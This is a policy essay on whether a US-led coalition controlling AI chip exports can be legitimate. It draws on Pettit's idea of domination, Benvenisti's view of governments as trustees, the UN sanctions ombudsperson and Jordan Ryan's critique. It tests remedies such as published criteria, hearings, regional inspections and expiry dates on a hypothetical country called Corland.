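The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people can be unfree even if nobody interferes with them. A slave with a kind master may do as he pleases, but only because the master allows it. Pettit calls this domination, which means being exposed to someone else's power to interfere and unable to control how they use it. He applies the idea to weak states as well as individuals.

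By this test, generous terms do not solve the problem. Arvania might get American chips cheaply for 20 years and still have to worry about what each new administration in Washington will do. Gomes expects dependence to persist even as running AI models becomes cheaper, because countries would rely less on scarce hardware but more on foreign platforms, which would also handle their data.

Critics of Pettit, such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, reply that freedom depends on how likely interference is. Almost any large country could invade a small neighbour, but that does not make all small countries equally unfree. Chip companies lose money when they refuse a sale, so a reliable customer may have little reason to fear being refused chips.

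Pettit argues that people who depend on someone's goodwill have to keep earning it. A statement Singapore's government issued on 16 November may be an example. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reports that a spokesperson said Singapore takes its reputation seriously and does not condone companies using their links to the country to break foreign laws. The government may well have been sincere, but it would have less need to vouch for itself in public if it could appeal against its place on the list. The coalition could reduce domination without giving up its power by letting others check how it uses that power. Weaker countries can also help themselves by negotiating together, as Pettit recommends, and four of the five listed countries already belong to the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN).

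### A hearing and reasons

Eyal Benvenisti, a scholar of international law, sees governments as trustees of humanity as well as of their own citizens. He argues that because governments control resources everyone needs, they must let affected foreigners speak, consider their views and explain the decision. A government may still put its own citizens first, but it should accommodate outsiders when it loses nothing by doing so. Benedict Kingsbury, Nico Krisch and Richard Stewart reached similar conclusions from existing practice. They described how international bodies and national agencies were adopting procedures that let foreigners take part in decisions affecting them, receive reasons and seek review, a development they called global administrative law.

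The United Nations' experience with terrorism sanctions gives some reason to think that a hearing can change the outcome, though it may achieve nothing if officials have already decided. In 2001 a Security Council committee put the Saudi businessman Yassin Kadi on a list of suspected al-Qaeda supporters, which led governments to freeze his assets. He had no hearing and did not see the evidence, and in 2008 the European Union's highest court annulled the European measures against him for that reason. The next year the Security Council created an ombudsperson to review requests for removal, and most of the cases completed since then have ended with the person or company coming off the list.

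The procedure changed outcomes, but only after a court had put pressure on the Security Council. No court has comparable power over the American list of countries, so a right to a hearing in Washington would depend on the goodwill of the government it is supposed to restrain, at least until Congress made it law.

### Can a closed coalition be legitimate?

In June 2026 Jordan Ryan, a former senior UN official, criticised Amodei's proposed coalition in an essay for the Toda Peace Institute. Ryan argues that a closed group of democracies can secure neither verification nor legitimacy. Verification requires inspectors to have access to the places where the dangers are, including countries the coalition excludes. Legitimacy requires those who must comply to have had some part in shaping the rules, and democracies weaken their own claim to authority when they shut others out of writing them. Ryan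 adds that many developing countries are especially exposed, because they have weak cyber defences and health systems with little spare capacity, yet they appear in Amodei's essay only as recipients of benefits.

Defenders can answer that the coalition would be open to newcomers, and that Amodei now also wants verifiable agreements with authoritarian governments. These points answer much of the complaint about verification but do less for legitimacy, because a country that joins later accepts terms it did not help to write. Sharing benefits would make the rules more worthwhile for outsiders, as Buchanan and Keohane require, but would not give outsiders any influence over them.

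The defenders' best argument is about speed. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares three groups that could write safety standards. It counts standards as legitimate if a broad range of interested parties takes part in developing them and the relevant countries endorse them.

| Group writing the standards | Speed of response | Legitimacy | Expertise |
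|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration on AI safety | High | Low | High |
| The United States and China, perhaps with those signatories | Medium | Medium | High |
| A broad membership, like that of the global standards bodies ISO and IEC | Low | High | Low |

ISO and IEC typically revise a standard every five years. If the computing needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, it falls almost 8,000-fold in that time, so a threshold set at the start would be useless by the end. In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) also expect the deepest cooperation among like-minded countries and propose building outwards from a core. But they want poorer countries to have better access to standards bodies, partly to make the standards more legitimate.

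Ryan accepts that universal agreements can fail. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention after a decade of work. Ryan takes this as a reason to start designing AI inspections early. The rejection also shows that one powerful government can stop a universal system, and the United States would be the leading member of an AI coalition. A small group could reasonably adopt an urgent standard first, as long as it gave later members a real chance to change it.

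Some critics from the global South would accept some export controls. Shekhar, who works for India's software industry association, accepts controls on countries shown to help China or Russia evade restrictions, but objects to suspicion without evidence. The Diffusion Rule would have restricted nearly three-quarters of the world's population, including India, a strategic partner of the United States. Gomes objects mainly to restrictions that offer poor countries no supervised alternative. These critics ask mainly for evidence and workable alternatives, which the coalition could provide without abandoning export controls.

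The United Nations offers states outside the coalition a voice, but little power. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In February 2026 it appointed the panel's 40 experts by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel assesses evidence on the risks and benefits of AI but does not prescribe policy. The dialogue brings together governments and other interested groups, and the General Assembly scheduled its first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI, and neither can inspect data centres or withhold chips.

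Ryan wants the General Assembly to go further and begin work on verifying frontier AI. American support seems unlikely, since the White House's science adviser told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. The coalition could still base its safety tests on the UN panel's findings. Outsiders would then have some influence over the evidence behind the rules, while the coalition kept control of its chips.

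### Testing the remedies on the country list

The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the five whose chip imports need a licence, and this power shows how such remedies might work. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes the listed countries in one place as having a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" and in another as having an "unacceptable" risk. These are different tests, because a risk can be above normal and still acceptable. A government cannot tell from either phrase how much diversion is too much.

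Suppose the Secretary wants to list Corland, the hypothetical country that already has 20,000 chips, after hearing that some of them have disappeared.

Corland would know what to fix if the criteria were published. The Commerce Department could announce, for example, that it lists a country if more than a set share of the country's chips is missing when inspectors check, or if its government refuses inspections. BIS already publishes conditions for some chip sales to China, so it can write such criteria. Smugglers might try to stay just below the limit, though the department could keep its detection methods secret. The larger drawback is that the United States would have to list a friendly country that failed the test, or explain why it had not.

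The government could also give Corland a hearing. A month's warning before listing would let Corland's companies rush to import chips, so the Secretary could impose the licence requirement at once, give Corland the main evidence, and hold the hearing within 60 days. This would delay the final decision somewhat and might reveal intelligence sources.

Exporters can already get limited review of decisions on individual licences. BIS normally tells an exporter why it intends to refuse an application and allows 20 days for a reply. The exporter can then appeal to the under secretary who heads BIS. The foreign buyer may have no part in this process, and Corland cannot use it to challenge its place on the list. A reviewer outside BIS, with access to secret evidence, could handle both kinds of complaint, much as the UN ombudsperson does for sanctions. The coalition would have to share sensitive files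 with the reviewer and accept losing some cases.

A regional body could check whether any of Corland's chips were missing. If 1 per cent were, inspectors who looked for 300 chosen at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one gone. Corland's neighbours might trust this result more than a claim from Washington. The United States would have to share shipping and customer records, which Malaysia and Singapore have also asked for, and rely on inspectors it did not command. American officials could repeat some of the inspections to catch careless or corrupt inspectors.

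Seats for recipient states would give them more of a say. A committee of supplier and recipient countries could examine each proposed listing and send it back once for further reasons. If the committee could block listings, the United States would lose its freedom to act alone, and members might protect one another. Members might also support listing a rival, because countries compete for data centres. Thailand, for example, could gain investment if the Secretary listed Corland, so it should not vote on that case.

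An expiry date would help even if Corland lost the argument. Its listing could end after a year unless the Secretary gave new reasons to keep it. This would require the department to review every country regularly, and some chip smugglers might wait for the restriction to lapse. Expiry dates also do little if renewal is automatic. The Bureau of Industry and Security extended a one-year suspension of a different rule on the day it was due to end, without first seeking public comment.

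The Secretary could publish criteria, hold prompt hearings and set expiry dates while keeping the final decision. This would meet most of Benvenisti's requirements with fairly little harm to security, but it would not satisfy Pettit, because Corland would still depend on the Secretary's judgement. An independent reviewer or a committee with the power to overturn a listing would come much closer to meeting Pettit's standard, but the Secretary could then no longer threaten to list a country to win concessions on tariffs or other matters. Of all the drawbacks, Washington may most dislike this loss of bargaining power.
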